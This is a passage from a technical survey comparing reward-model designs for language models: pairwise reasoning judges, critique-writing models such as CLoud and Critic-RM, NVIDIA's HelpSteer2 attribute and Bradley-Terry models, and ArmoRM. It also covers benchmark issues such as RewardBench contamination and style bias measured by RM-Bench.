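$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(v_w, I_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v_w, I_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(v_l, I_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v_l, I_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}\right),$$

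where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy. The loss falls as the successful reasoning becomes more likely, relative to the frozen copy, than the failed reasoning. This version reached 73.9% on UltraFeedback, level with the Bradley-Terry model.

On RewardBench, the reasoning model scored 81.9, while the same base model trained to name the better answer without reasoning scored 78.9. But the 81.9 comes from a majority vote over 32 samples, and Mahan and colleagues report that voting adds 3.8 points. A single sample would therefore score about 78.1, slightly below the model that doesn't reason. Voting helps on pairs where most samples are right. If the model picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority vote over 32 samples is almost always right. The reasoning model's lead comes mainly from Safety, where it scores 91.0 and the best trained model without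 reasoning scores 81.8. The two are close in the other three categories.

Better evidence for the hypothesis comes from training on UltraInteract, a dataset of solutions to mathematics, code and logic problems. After this training, the model that reasons scored 87.2 on RewardBench's Reasoning category, compared with 70.8 for the one that doesn't, a gap far too large for voting to explain. The Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance, although it had ranked about 94% of held-out UltraInteract pairs correctly, more than the reasoning model's 90.2%. It had probably learned to prefer a style that is more common among the incorrect solutions in RewardBench, as some scalar models do on the benchmark's mathematics pairs. Writing out a check may protect against this, because the verdict then depends more on the content of the solution.

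### How CLoud combines a critique with a reward head

Ankner and colleagues kept the Bradley-Terry score and added a critique in front of it. Their model, CLoud, has two output layers on one network. The language-modelling head writes a critique $\hat c$ of the answer, and the reward head then turns the prompt, the answer and the critique into a number:

$$\hat c \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y), \qquad R = r(x, y, \hat c).$$

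The model scores one answer at a time, and its score is continuous.

Training has three stages. First, the network learns to imitate critiques by a much larger teacher, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Next, the trained network writes new critiques of all the answers, and these replace the teacher's. Finally, both heads train on the new critiques with a joint loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,\hat c^+) - r(x,y^-,\hat c^-)\big)}_{\text{preference}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\big(-\log p(\hat c^+ \mid x,y^+) - \log p(\hat c^- \mid x,y^-)\big)}_{\text{critique writing}}.$$

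The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with critiques added to the input. The second term preserves the network's ability to write critiques and discourages overfitting to the preference labels. The weight $\lambda$ was 1.25 for the 8B model and 0.75 for the 70B model.

The second stage exists because the teacher isn't available when the model is in use. Suppose the teacher's critiques mention a calculation error only when there is one. A reward head trained on them would learn to lower the score sharply whenever a critique mentions an error. The 8B model's own critiques contain false alarms and miss real errors, so the head would give them too much weight. Training the head on the model's own critiques can teach it how reliable they are. Mahan and colleagues found a similar effect with pairwise verdicts. Training entirely on GPT-4's reasoning gave 70.5 on RewardBench, while training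 on the model's own reasoning gave about 77.

### CLoud's results

CLoud and its Bradley-Terry baseline use the same Llama-3 base models, prompts, answers and preference labels, and the team tuned the settings of both. The prompts come in equal parts from UltraFeedback and UltraInteract. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt, and the 405B teacher chose the better one. The figures below are differences from the Bradley-Terry baseline in percentage points. For the models trained on the teacher's critiques, these differences were calculated by subtracting the losses the paper reports.

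| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, trained on own critiques | +4.65 | +5.84 |
| RewardBench, trained on teacher's critiques | −0.95 | +2.81 |
| Best-of-16 win rate, trained on own critiques | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Best-of-16 win rate, trained on teacher's critiques | −1.47 | −0.67 |

Both RewardBench gains are well above the roughly 2.2 points needed for statistical significance at these accuracies, even if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. The team trained each model with two random seeds, which gives some protection against a lucky run. CLoud was ahead in all four categories.

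Skipping the second stage lowers accuracy by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B. The 8B model loses more than it had gained from critiques, so it would have done better without them. The 70B model keeps about half its gain, presumably because its own critiques are closer to the teacher's. A model therefore needs both the ability to write a critique and a reward head that relies on it to the right degree.

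The best-of-16 gains are much smaller. In this test, the reward model picks one of 16 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. A judge then compares the pick with an answer by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A gain of 1.84 points is about nine more wins, and a gain of 0.89 points is four or five. RewardBench pairs often contain a planted error or answers from models of different strength, while 16 answers from one model tend to be of similar quality, so a better reward model has less to gain from choosing among them.

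Averaging the scores over up to 16 critiques helped only on Reasoning, by at most 0.70 points at 8B and 0.49 at 70B, and didn't help best-of-N. Within Reasoning, the 8B model's accuracy kept rising with more critiques only on pairs with answers of one or two sentences. On longer answers, it fell after eight critiques. This doesn't fit well with the idea that more written reasoning helps most where a judgment needs many steps, though the number of sentences is a crude measure of steps. Voting helped Mahan and colleagues' model far more. That model gives a verdict without a score, sampled with considerable randomness, so a single sample discards information about how close the decision was. CLoud's continuous score already includes some of that information.

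### What CLoud takes from its 405B teacher

In these experiments, the teacher, a 405B model, labels the training pairs, writes the first critiques and judges the best-of-16 contest. CLoud and the baseline both train on its labels, but only CLoud also trains on its critiques, with two detailed ones for each pair. Some of CLoud's gain could therefore come from this extra training data and not from writing a critique before each score. One way to find out would be to train a model on the critiques as CLoud does and then have it score answers without writing any, but Ankner and colleagues don't report such a test.

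CLoud also learns the teacher's criteria for a good answer. The team's prompt told the teacher to consider whether an answer is helpful, relevant and concise, and to point out missing information. The 8B model's critiques apply these criteria even where they don't fit. In an example that the team drew at random from the Reasoning category, the task is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The answer is −2. According to the model's critique of the correct solution, it should include an introduction to the quadratic formula, an explanation of why the result is negative and a reason to find the problem interesting. The other solution arrives at −1, which its critique treats as correct. The reward head still scores the correct solution higher, at 0.0027 compared with −0.0149.

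The critique can't have helped here by finding the error. The reward head also takes the prompt and the answer as input, and its higher score for the better solution may have come from those. Or the score may have depended on the critique's tone, since the critique of the wrong solution also recommends checking the result. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that CLoud can be right for reasons that aren't in its critique.

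Nobody filtered the teacher's critiques for accuracy, so CLoud was also trained on the teacher's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues warned that unfiltered critiques would lead to poor checks on reasoning tasks. CLoud still beat its baseline on Reasoning at both sizes, so the mistakes at most reduced its advantage. The teacher also judged the best-of-16 contest, which favors answers that match its preferences. Both reward models learned those preferences from the labels, but CLoud also learned them from the critiques, so the contest may favor CLoud.

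Later work reduces the dependence on a single teacher. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), on reward models for stories, keeps a synthetic judgment only if several teacher models agree on it whichever of the two stories comes first. This is one of the stricter filters of its kind. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares critiques with human feedback. GPT-5.5 turns a person's written comments on two answers into a checklist, and the evaluation measures how many of the checklist's points the critique recovers.

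### Critic-RM filters its own critiques

In November 2024, a team at Meta trained a critique-writing reward model without a larger teacher. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds this model, Critic-RM, on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which writes its own training critiques. Llama writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The team keeps a preference pair only if the preferred answer's average score is higher than the rejected answer's. Llama then refines the remaining critiques, either by summarising the ten or by rating them and keeping the best two.

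Like CLoud, Critic-RM learns to write critiques and to predict a reward from them, but the balance between the two losses changes during training:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \lambda(t)\,\ell_{\text{critique}} + \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\ell_{\text{preference}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first pass over the data and falls steadily to 0.1 during the second. Critique writing benefits from repeated training on varied examples, but reward models tend to overfit if they are trained on the preference labels more than once.

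Yu and colleagues also retrained the earlier methods on the same preference pairs and base model, with these results on RewardBench:

| | Chat Hard | Overall | Overall, averaging 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 74.5 | 86.4 | – |
| Method of Ye and colleagues | 76.8 | 87.3 | – |
| CLoud | 75.6 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 77.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 79.6 | 90.5 | 91.0 |

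The paper reports gains of 3.7% to 4.7% over the Bradley-Terry model. These are relative changes, equivalent to 3.2 and 4.1 points. One critique per answer is enough to achieve them. On CrossEval, a test of several skills outside the training data, the Bradley-Terry model averages 70.1, CLoud 72.0, and the two versions of Critic-RM 73.0 and 74.7.

Critic-RM therefore answers part of the worry about CLoud, since it shows that a model can gain from critiques that no stronger model wrote. But CLoud's lead over the baseline shrinks from 5.84 points to 1.2 in this comparison, which is within chance. A stronger baseline leaves fewer errors to correct, but this explains only part of the drop, because CLoud also removed a smaller share of the errors, about a tenth here compared with about a quarter in the original 70B experiment. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between CLoud and Critic-RM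 to the quality of the critiques, and accuracy does fall when they leave out the filter. But the filter also removes pairs on which the model's scores contradict the human label, and some of those labels must be wrong. Cleaner pairs would help any reward model, so part of Critic-RM's lead may have nothing to do with critiques unless the baseline used the filtered set too.

Most of Critic-RM's gain over the Bradley-Terry model comes from the column headed Safety, where its two versions score 94.5 and 94.1, compared with 83.8. No other category improves by more than about 5 points. The heading may be unreliable, because the table swaps Safety and Reasoning in the scores copied from the leaderboard. If the column does show Safety, the result agrees with that of Mahan and colleagues, whose reasoning model also gained most there. Both teams started from models that Meta had already trained to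 decline dangerous requests. Writing a critique may draw on that training directly, whereas a new reward head has to learn from preference pairs which requests should be declined.

### CLoud's scores beside those of attribute models

On RewardBench, CLoud averages roughly 76 for the 8B model and 83 for the 70B model, as read from the paper's charts. ArmoRM, an 8B model that writes no critiques, had scored 90.8 two months earlier. More than half of the gap between ArmoRM and the larger CLoud model comes from Chat Hard, where CLoud scores about 58 and ArmoRM 76.8.

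The training data can explain most of this. CLoud was trained on pairs of answers from one small model, which would seldom include a fluent answer to the wrong question, the kind of mistake that Chat Hard tests. When Yu and colleagues retrained CLoud on human preference data with an instruction-tuned base model, its Chat Hard score rose to 75.6. Even the plain Bradley-Terry model in their study beats the original 70B CLoud by more than 3 points overall. Changing the data and base model thus had as much effect as adding critiques, so CLoud's deficit against ArmoRM is weak evidence about which design is better.

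Critic-RM's scores also don't show whether critique writing or attribute scoring is more accurate. Critic-RM scores 90.5, above the HelpSteer2 model of the same size (88.8) and below Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (92.0), but Yu and colleagues copied the other two models' scores from elsewhere, and the models differ in training data and base model. The team had data for a closer comparison, since part of Critic-RM's training data is HelpSteer2, which rates each answer on several attributes. But they merged those ratings into one score per answer and then used the scores to label answers as preferred or rejected, so the Bradley-Terry baseline wasn't trained on the separate ratings that an attribute regression model would have used.

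## October 2024: a comparison on the same prompts and answers

In October 2024, NVIDIA's HelpSteer team trained attribute regression, Bradley-Terry and critique models on human judgments of the same answers, starting each model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). The main question was whether regression or Bradley-Terry training works better, and the critique model was a side experiment. Still, the study is one of very few that compare attributes and critiques directly.

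### Ratings, preferences and reasons

Each annotator saw a prompt with two answers and rated both on the five HelpSteer2 attributes. The annotator then chose a preference from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and wrote a justification. The scale has no 0 because the team wanted annotators to look for small differences. However, annotators could mark both answers as invalid.

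Researchers often skip the second step and treat the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. In early experiments, the team found that such converted labels train Bradley-Terry models poorly, partly because ratings are coarse. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Overall, though, preferences correlate closely with differences in helpfulness ratings, at 0.90.

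Three to five people judged most pairs. As with the HelpSteer2 ratings, the team averaged the three preferences that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if the preferences were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the team would drop that pair. This removed 10% of the pairs. The team also dropped the 22% of the remaining pairs whose average rounded to 0. This left 7,118 pairs, including 6,766 for training. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88, again partly because the filter removes disagreement.

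The models' training wasn't exactly matched. Regression models can learn from two equally good answers, so they were trained on the full HelpSteer2 ratings, which cover about 50% more prompts than the Bradley-Terry models' training data. They also made two passes over the data, while the Bradley-Terry models made one because a second pass made them overfit.

### Using the strength of a preference

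The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Let $\Delta$ be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and let $m$ be the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. Wang and colleagues compared three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regular}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

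The margin loss comes from Meta's work on Llama 2 and pushes the two scores at least $m$ apart. The scaled loss is the team's own, and has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. The differences are easiest to see in a few cases:

| | Right by 1, slight preference | Right by 1, strong preference | Wrong by 3, strong preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.31 | 0.31 | 3.05 |
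| Margin | 0.69 | 2.13 | 6.00 |
| Scaled | 0.31 | 0.94 | 9.15 |

In the middle column, the model already ranks the pair correctly, but the margin loss is still high, so training keeps adjusting the model for a pair that needs little correction. The scaled loss gives more weight to serious mistakes. It may also be less affected by labelling errors, since annotators are more likely to get a slight preference wrong than a strong one.

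A Bradley-Terry model normally starts with an untrained scoring layer. The team also tried starting from a regression model that predicts only helpfulness, whose scores already run from about 0 to 4. With the scaled loss, this raised the RewardBench score from 92.7 to 93.7, compared with 93.0 for the regression model itself. Repeating the Bradley-Terry stage with preferences derived from the ratings gave 92.9, which suggests that the new preference labels contain information that the ratings lack. These gains are within chance unless the models make mostly the same mistakes, which is likely for models so closely related. The reverse order, regression after Bradley-Terry, gave only 92.2. Bradley-Terry scores can be as low as −35, so a regression model that starts from them begins with very large errors.

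A last step, called ExPO, extrapolates the change in the network's weights $\theta$ between the two stages:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{regression}} + 1.52\,\big(\theta_{\text{scaled}} - \theta_{\text{regression}}\big).$$

The team found the factor 1.52 by search. The extrapolated model scored 94.1, and NVIDIA released it as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. According to NVIDIA's documentation page, *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, the model ranked first overall on RewardBench on 1 October 2024 and is a fifth the size of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. It was trained on one rating, helpfulness, and then on preferences, and it outputs a single score, so it is not an attribute regression model like the previous leader.

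### What the scores show about attributes

These are the RewardBench results. The last row comes from the public leaderboard, and the others are the team's own models.

| | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness alone | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, regular | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
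| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Scaled, started from helpfulness model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same with ExPO | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Pairwise, verdict alone | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Pairwise Justifier, justification then verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
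| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted as judge | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |

Neither extra attributes nor written justifications raised overall accuracy. Predicting five attributes instead of one lowered the overall score by 0.6 points and raised the Chat Hard score by 1.3 points, or six pairs. Both differences are small enough to be easily explained by chance. The five-attribute model also had an advantage, because the team chose its weights on RewardBench itself by trying every combination between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1. Even the best of these roughly four million combinations didn't beat the helpfulness rating alone.

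We would expect this if the helpfulness rating already covers most of what the other ratings measure, as its close correlation with correctness suggests. The result applies to a fixed weighted sum of five closely related ratings, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from ArmoRM's wider set of objectives and prompt-dependent weights.

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch also score about the same, at 93.0 and 92.7. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why the two objectives should lead to similar rankings. If a regression model's scores for two answers are both close to the true values, the difference between the scores is close to the true difference, and the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters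 less than whether training uses all the information in them, including the strength of each preference.

### Why the justifications didn't help

The Pairwise Justifier reads a prompt and two answers, then writes a comparison that ends by naming the better one. It learned by imitating the annotators' justifications, which average four sentences, or about 100 words. To reduce position bias, the team also trained it on each pair with the answers swapped.

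The pairwise model that writes a justification before its verdict scores 88.1, which is 3.4 points below the regular Bradley-Terry model and more than chance would explain. But this gap also includes the effect of reading the answers together instead of scoring them one at a time. The better baseline is the pairwise model that gives only a verdict, which scores 90.0. Writing a justification first lowered the score by 1.9 points, just over the 1.8 needed for statistical significance if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Each model had only one reported run, so an unlucky seed could account for some of the difference.

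Wang and colleagues suspect that the pairwise task is harder because the model must in effect score both answers and then compare them. This could explain why the verdict-only model trails the scalar models, but not the further 1.9 points, because both pairwise models face the same task. A 70B Llama 3.1 model from the SFR-Judges family scored 92.7 on the leaderboard, so the task is not too hard for a model of this size. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the developers of these judges trained them on good and bad judgments, some with written critiques, for tasks that include pairwise comparison.

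The team suggests that the extra loss arises because a model chooses better when it works out for itself why one answer is better than when it relies on human explanations. The category scores support this mainly for Reasoning, where the justifier is 6.0 points behind the verdict-only model. That difference accounts for 1.5 points of the 1.9-point overall gap and is far too large to be chance. On Chat Hard, the justifier is 2.2 points ahead, but this amounts to ten pairs and could easily be luck. The human justifications therefore lowered accuracy mostly on mathematics and code. HelpSteer2 excludes programming prompts, so the model had no human example of how to judge code.

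The untrained base model scored 86.0 on Reasoning when prompted to judge. Training on verdicts alone raised this to 90.9, while training on justifications lowered it to 84.9. The model trained on justifications may have learned to write short, general comparisons like those annotators write, even where checking each step would have worked better.

The way annotators wrote their justifications probably made this worse. About 85% of justifications state the preference in the first sentence and then give reasons. The team moved the preference to the end for training so that the model would give its reasons first, but the text still explains a decision already made. In one example from the guidelines, the annotator writes that an answer has wrong facts about respiration, without working through which facts are wrong. The guidelines also told annotators to search the internet when unsure, which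 the model couldn't do. A model that imitates such text learns to assert that an answer contains errors without finding them. The training loss adds to the problem because it covers every word of the justification, and the verdict is only a small part of the text.

### More data, or a different way to learn

Wang and colleagues warn that their result comes from a small general-domain dataset with free-form justifications. Their ablation suggests that the dataset's size matters. With one justification for each pair (6,287 in all), the model scored 86.1 overall and 71.7 on Chat Hard. With up to three (23,487), it scored 88.1 and 82.2. The Chat Hard gain is too large to be chance, and it came even though the larger set is noisier, since it includes pairs on which the annotators' preferences had cancelled out, with reasons given for both sides. However, the Reasoning score fell from 87.2 to 84.9.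 More justifications of the same kind might therefore have made the model a better judge of chat without closing the gap on mathematics and code.

The training method may matter more. Mahan and colleagues found that imitating successful reasoning did not help on their preference data until the model also learned from failures. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), also from October, trains a judge on contrasts between its own correct and incorrect judgments and gives imitation only a small weight in the loss. The Pairwise Justifier was not trained on its own critiques, so its training did not penalise plausible justifications that led it to the wrong verdict.

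Later experiments compare imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the judgments it produces. *EnGRICH* includes such a comparison on 12,000 pairs with human critiques from HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the series. These are mean accuracies over seven benchmarks:

| | 4B base model | 12B base model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
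| Reinforcement learning, rewarding agreement with them | 65.9 | 66.6 |

Imitation made the smaller model worse, while reinforcement learning on the same data improved both models. The reward also depended on a correct verdict, so the critiques may account for only part of the improvement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by adding agreement with human critiques to a reward for correct verdicts. In its ablation of a 7B model, scores on seven test sets average 63.4 with the addition and 61.6 without it. (The paper prints 64.8 for the first average, which doesn't match the seven scores it lists.) Human explanations can therefore improve a critique model when they are used to grade its critiques, even though training the model to imitate them seems to work badly.

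Even with reinforcement learning, a critique model doesn't always score higher than a Bradley-Terry model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the NVIDIA team used reinforcement learning to train a critique model on the October 2024 preference data. It scored 81.7 on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, against 77.3 for a Bradley-Terry model. But the critique model started from a model already trained to reason, while the Bradley-Terry model started from the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. When the team started both from that ordinary model and trained them on the larger HelpSteer3 data, the critique model scored 72.5 and the Bradley-Terry model 78.5. This result may have been specific to the team's set-up, since *J1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the same ordinary model's score from 65.8 to 69.6 on a different benchmark. Reinforcement learning also took far more computation. On the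 October 2024 data, it used 1,475 node-hours (hours on a machine with eight graphics cards), compared with 32 for the Pairwise Justifier and 8 for the Bradley-Terry model.

### Relying on RewardBench

The October 2024 comparison evaluated reward models only on RewardBench. For each learning rate, the team tested several saved versions of a model and reported the one with the best RewardBench score. This inflates all the scores somewhat, but probably by similar amounts. Contamination seems to be a minor problem. After submission, the benchmark's maintainers told the team that 42 training prompts shared at least seven consecutive words with test prompts, and a new run without those prompts scored 93.3 instead of 93.7.

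The labels in Chat Hard are a more serious concern. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scores 85.7 there, behind the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 91.4. Wang and colleagues found that the gap is at most 2.2 points on the three subsets labeled by humans, but between 10.8 and 19.2 points on the three labeled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data include GPT-4 judgments, so part of its lead may come from agreeing with GPT-4 rather than from better judgment. The HelpSteer2 models and the Pairwise Justifier were trained only on human judgments, so comparisons among them are fairer than comparisons with outside models.

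The order of the leading models can change from one benchmark to another. On RewardBench, the scalar model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scores 94.1, ahead of Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, which gives its verdict as text and scores 93.3. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on answers that draw on retrieved documents, and there Nemotron averages 70.8 and Skywork-Critic 78.3. Another scalar model of the same size, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averages 76.6 on that test, so not all scalar models fall far behind.

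## October 2024 to 2025: harder benchmarks and the changed ranking

By October 2024, the top scores on RewardBench were close together. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) lists seven released models scoring between 90.2 and 93.8. They include Bradley-Terry models, the attribute regression models ArmoRM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and two judges that give their verdicts as text. Most adjacent models in the list differ by half a point or less, too little to distinguish from chance. Scores kept rising. INF-ORM, a 70B scalar model, had a reported score of 95.0. Skywork's developers reached 96.8 with a model they didn't release, and wrote that they couldn't tell whether it judged better or had overfitted to the benchmark.

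The single-score models that overtook ArmoRM were trained partly on its attribute-based judgments. ArmoRM chose the better answer in 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs (73%) used to train the Skywork-Reward models, which are single-score Bradley-Terry models. It scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), INF-ORM's developers reused a cleaned version of these training pairs and added a GPT-4o label for how much better each preferred answer was.

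The 8B Skywork model outscores ArmoRM 92.5 to 90.8 only because of Chat Hard, where it scores 87.3 to ArmoRM's 76.8. ArmoRM scores slightly higher in the other three categories. The Chat Hard lead probably comes from OffsetBias, a set of 8,504 pairs in the Skywork data whose rejected answers read well but contain specific errors.

### Training data that overlaps with the test

Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's first author, found that many of the benchmark's prompts also occur in the Skywork data. Writing on GitHub as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Lambert counted 673 test prompts that share at least seven consecutive words with a training prompt. Grouped by category, the counts are:

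| | Overlapping prompts | All prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37 | 358 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 41 | 456 | 9% |
| Safety | 65 | 740 | 9% |
| Reasoning: mathematics | 233 | 447 | 52% |
| Reasoning: code | 297 | 984 | 30% |
| Total | 673 | 2,985 | 23% |

The code matches number 44 to 53 in each of the six programming languages, so they probably involve the same fifty or so tasks.

Most of the overlap came from Magpie, a method that gives a chat model an empty conversation template and lets it write the user's question. Lambert suspects that the model used here, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on some of the test prompts and reproduced them instead of writing new questions.

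The problem goes beyond Skywork. Liu and colleagues ran Lambert's script on Preference 700K, a mixture that Dong and colleagues assembled, and found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts. All eight sources of that mixture are among the ten datasets used to train ArmoRM's backbone, so ArmoRM's RewardBench scores are in doubt for the same reason.

However, removing the overlap didn't lower the scores. Skywork's developers dropped 4,957 pairs and retrained both models. The 27B model's score rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the 8B model's from 92.5 to 93.1. On Reasoning, where the overlap was largest, the 27B model's score rose from 96.1 to 98.1. The new runs also used a validation set to decide when to stop training, so the data weren't the only change. But a further run without any matching prompts gave almost the same results. A plausible reason is that only the prompts matched, so a model trained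 on a question with two answers by Llama still had to judge two different answers in the test.

Test material can also enter a reward model through its base model's training data. This matters especially for critique models because they rely on the base model's ability to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues, who reward critiques for agreeing with human ones, try to limit this contamination by using only benchmarks released no earlier than a month before their base model.

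### How RM-Bench separates style from content

Style bias distorted RewardBench scores more than this overlap did. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier figures showing that the longer answer is preferred 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length. This preference seldom lowers a reward model's RewardBench score, because many of the benchmark's pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and style is enough to identify the strong model's answer.

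*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024, a different team from Skywork's) is a benchmark on which reward models get no such help from style. In one of its examples, a reward model gives 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raises its score to 4.66.

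In most of RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer. For Chat, it was prompted to insert a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked both versions. For Math and Code, it generated many answers, and reference solutions or unit tests were used to pick a right and a wrong one. Safety has 157 harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, where a refusal is the wrong answer, and 284 harmful prompts, where an uncensored Llama model wrote the wrong answer. The prompts come largely from the same sources as RewardBench's, so RM-Bench doesn't remove the risk of overlap.

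Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons for each prompt. Easy is the average accuracy on the three comparisons where the right answer has the richer style, Normal is the average on the three where the styles match, and Hard is the average on the three where the wrong answer has the richer style.

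To see what a style bias does to these numbers, take an invented reward model whose score is a judgment of content plus a bonus of 0 for a concise answer, 2 for a detailed one and 4 for a detailed one with Markdown. On content alone, the right answer leads by 5 points on 10% of prompts, by 3 on 15% and by 1 on 45%. It trails by 1 point on 20% and by 3 on 10%. If the right answer is concise and the wrong one detailed, the right one wins only when it leads by more than 2 points on content, which is the case for 25% of prompts. Working out all nine cells this way gives the following accuracies:

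| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer concise | 70 | 25 | 10 |
| Right answer detailed | 90 | 70 | 25 |
| Right answer with Markdown | 100 | 90 | 70 |

$$\text{Easy} = \frac{90+100+90}{3} = 93.3, \qquad \text{Normal} = 70, \qquad \text{Hard} = \frac{25+10+25}{3} = 20.$$

The model scores content the same way in every cell. Real models can be this biased. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone scores 93.3, 72.1 and 18.6 on the three Chat splits, which shows that it strongly favors length, Markdown or both when content is held nearly constant. Dong and colleagues had earlier found only a weak correlation between its scores and answer length, which suggested that it had almost no length bias.

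A model can score high on Hard because it prefers short answers, not because it judges well. One such model in the study scores 69.6 on Hard but only 53.6 on Easy. The Normal score is the best guide to how well a model judges content, though the answers it compares aren't fully matched in length. In Chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351.

### Attribute models on RM-Bench

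These are the results for the most relevant models. ArmoRM's results come from Wang and colleagues, who report only the three splits and their average. The other results come from Liu and colleagues.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Bradley-Terry (8B) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
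| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, attributes | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
| ArmoRM, attributes (8B) | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 69.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry model, source of ArmoRM's backbone (8B) | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 | 61.3 | 63.2 | 54.8 | 88.7 |

ArmoRM led the Bradley-Terry model by 6.1 points on RewardBench and leads it by 2.2 here. It is 12.5 points ahead on Hard, level on Normal, and 6.1 points behind on Easy. The results come from separate evaluations, but the gap on Hard is about six times its standard error, even assuming the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

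ArmoRM's verbosity correction should produce this pattern. The similar Normal scores suggest that the 19 objectives, the gating network and the extra training data did little to help the model find errors when the two answers have the same style. Much of ArmoRM's gain on RewardBench's Chat Hard category may therefore come from a weaker preference for long, fluent answers, with the new data also contributing.

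Nemotron-4-340B-Reward has almost the same profile as ArmoRM. It has the best Hard score of the thirteen models with the highest averages. This supports NVIDIA's claim that predicting several attributes helps to separate quality from length, though the two attribute models also differ from their rivals in training data. Liu and colleagues also plotted the model's separate ratings for correctness and verbosity. The correctness ratings for right and wrong answers differ clearly only in Safety. In Math and Code, these ratings overlap heavily, so they often don't identify the correct answer.

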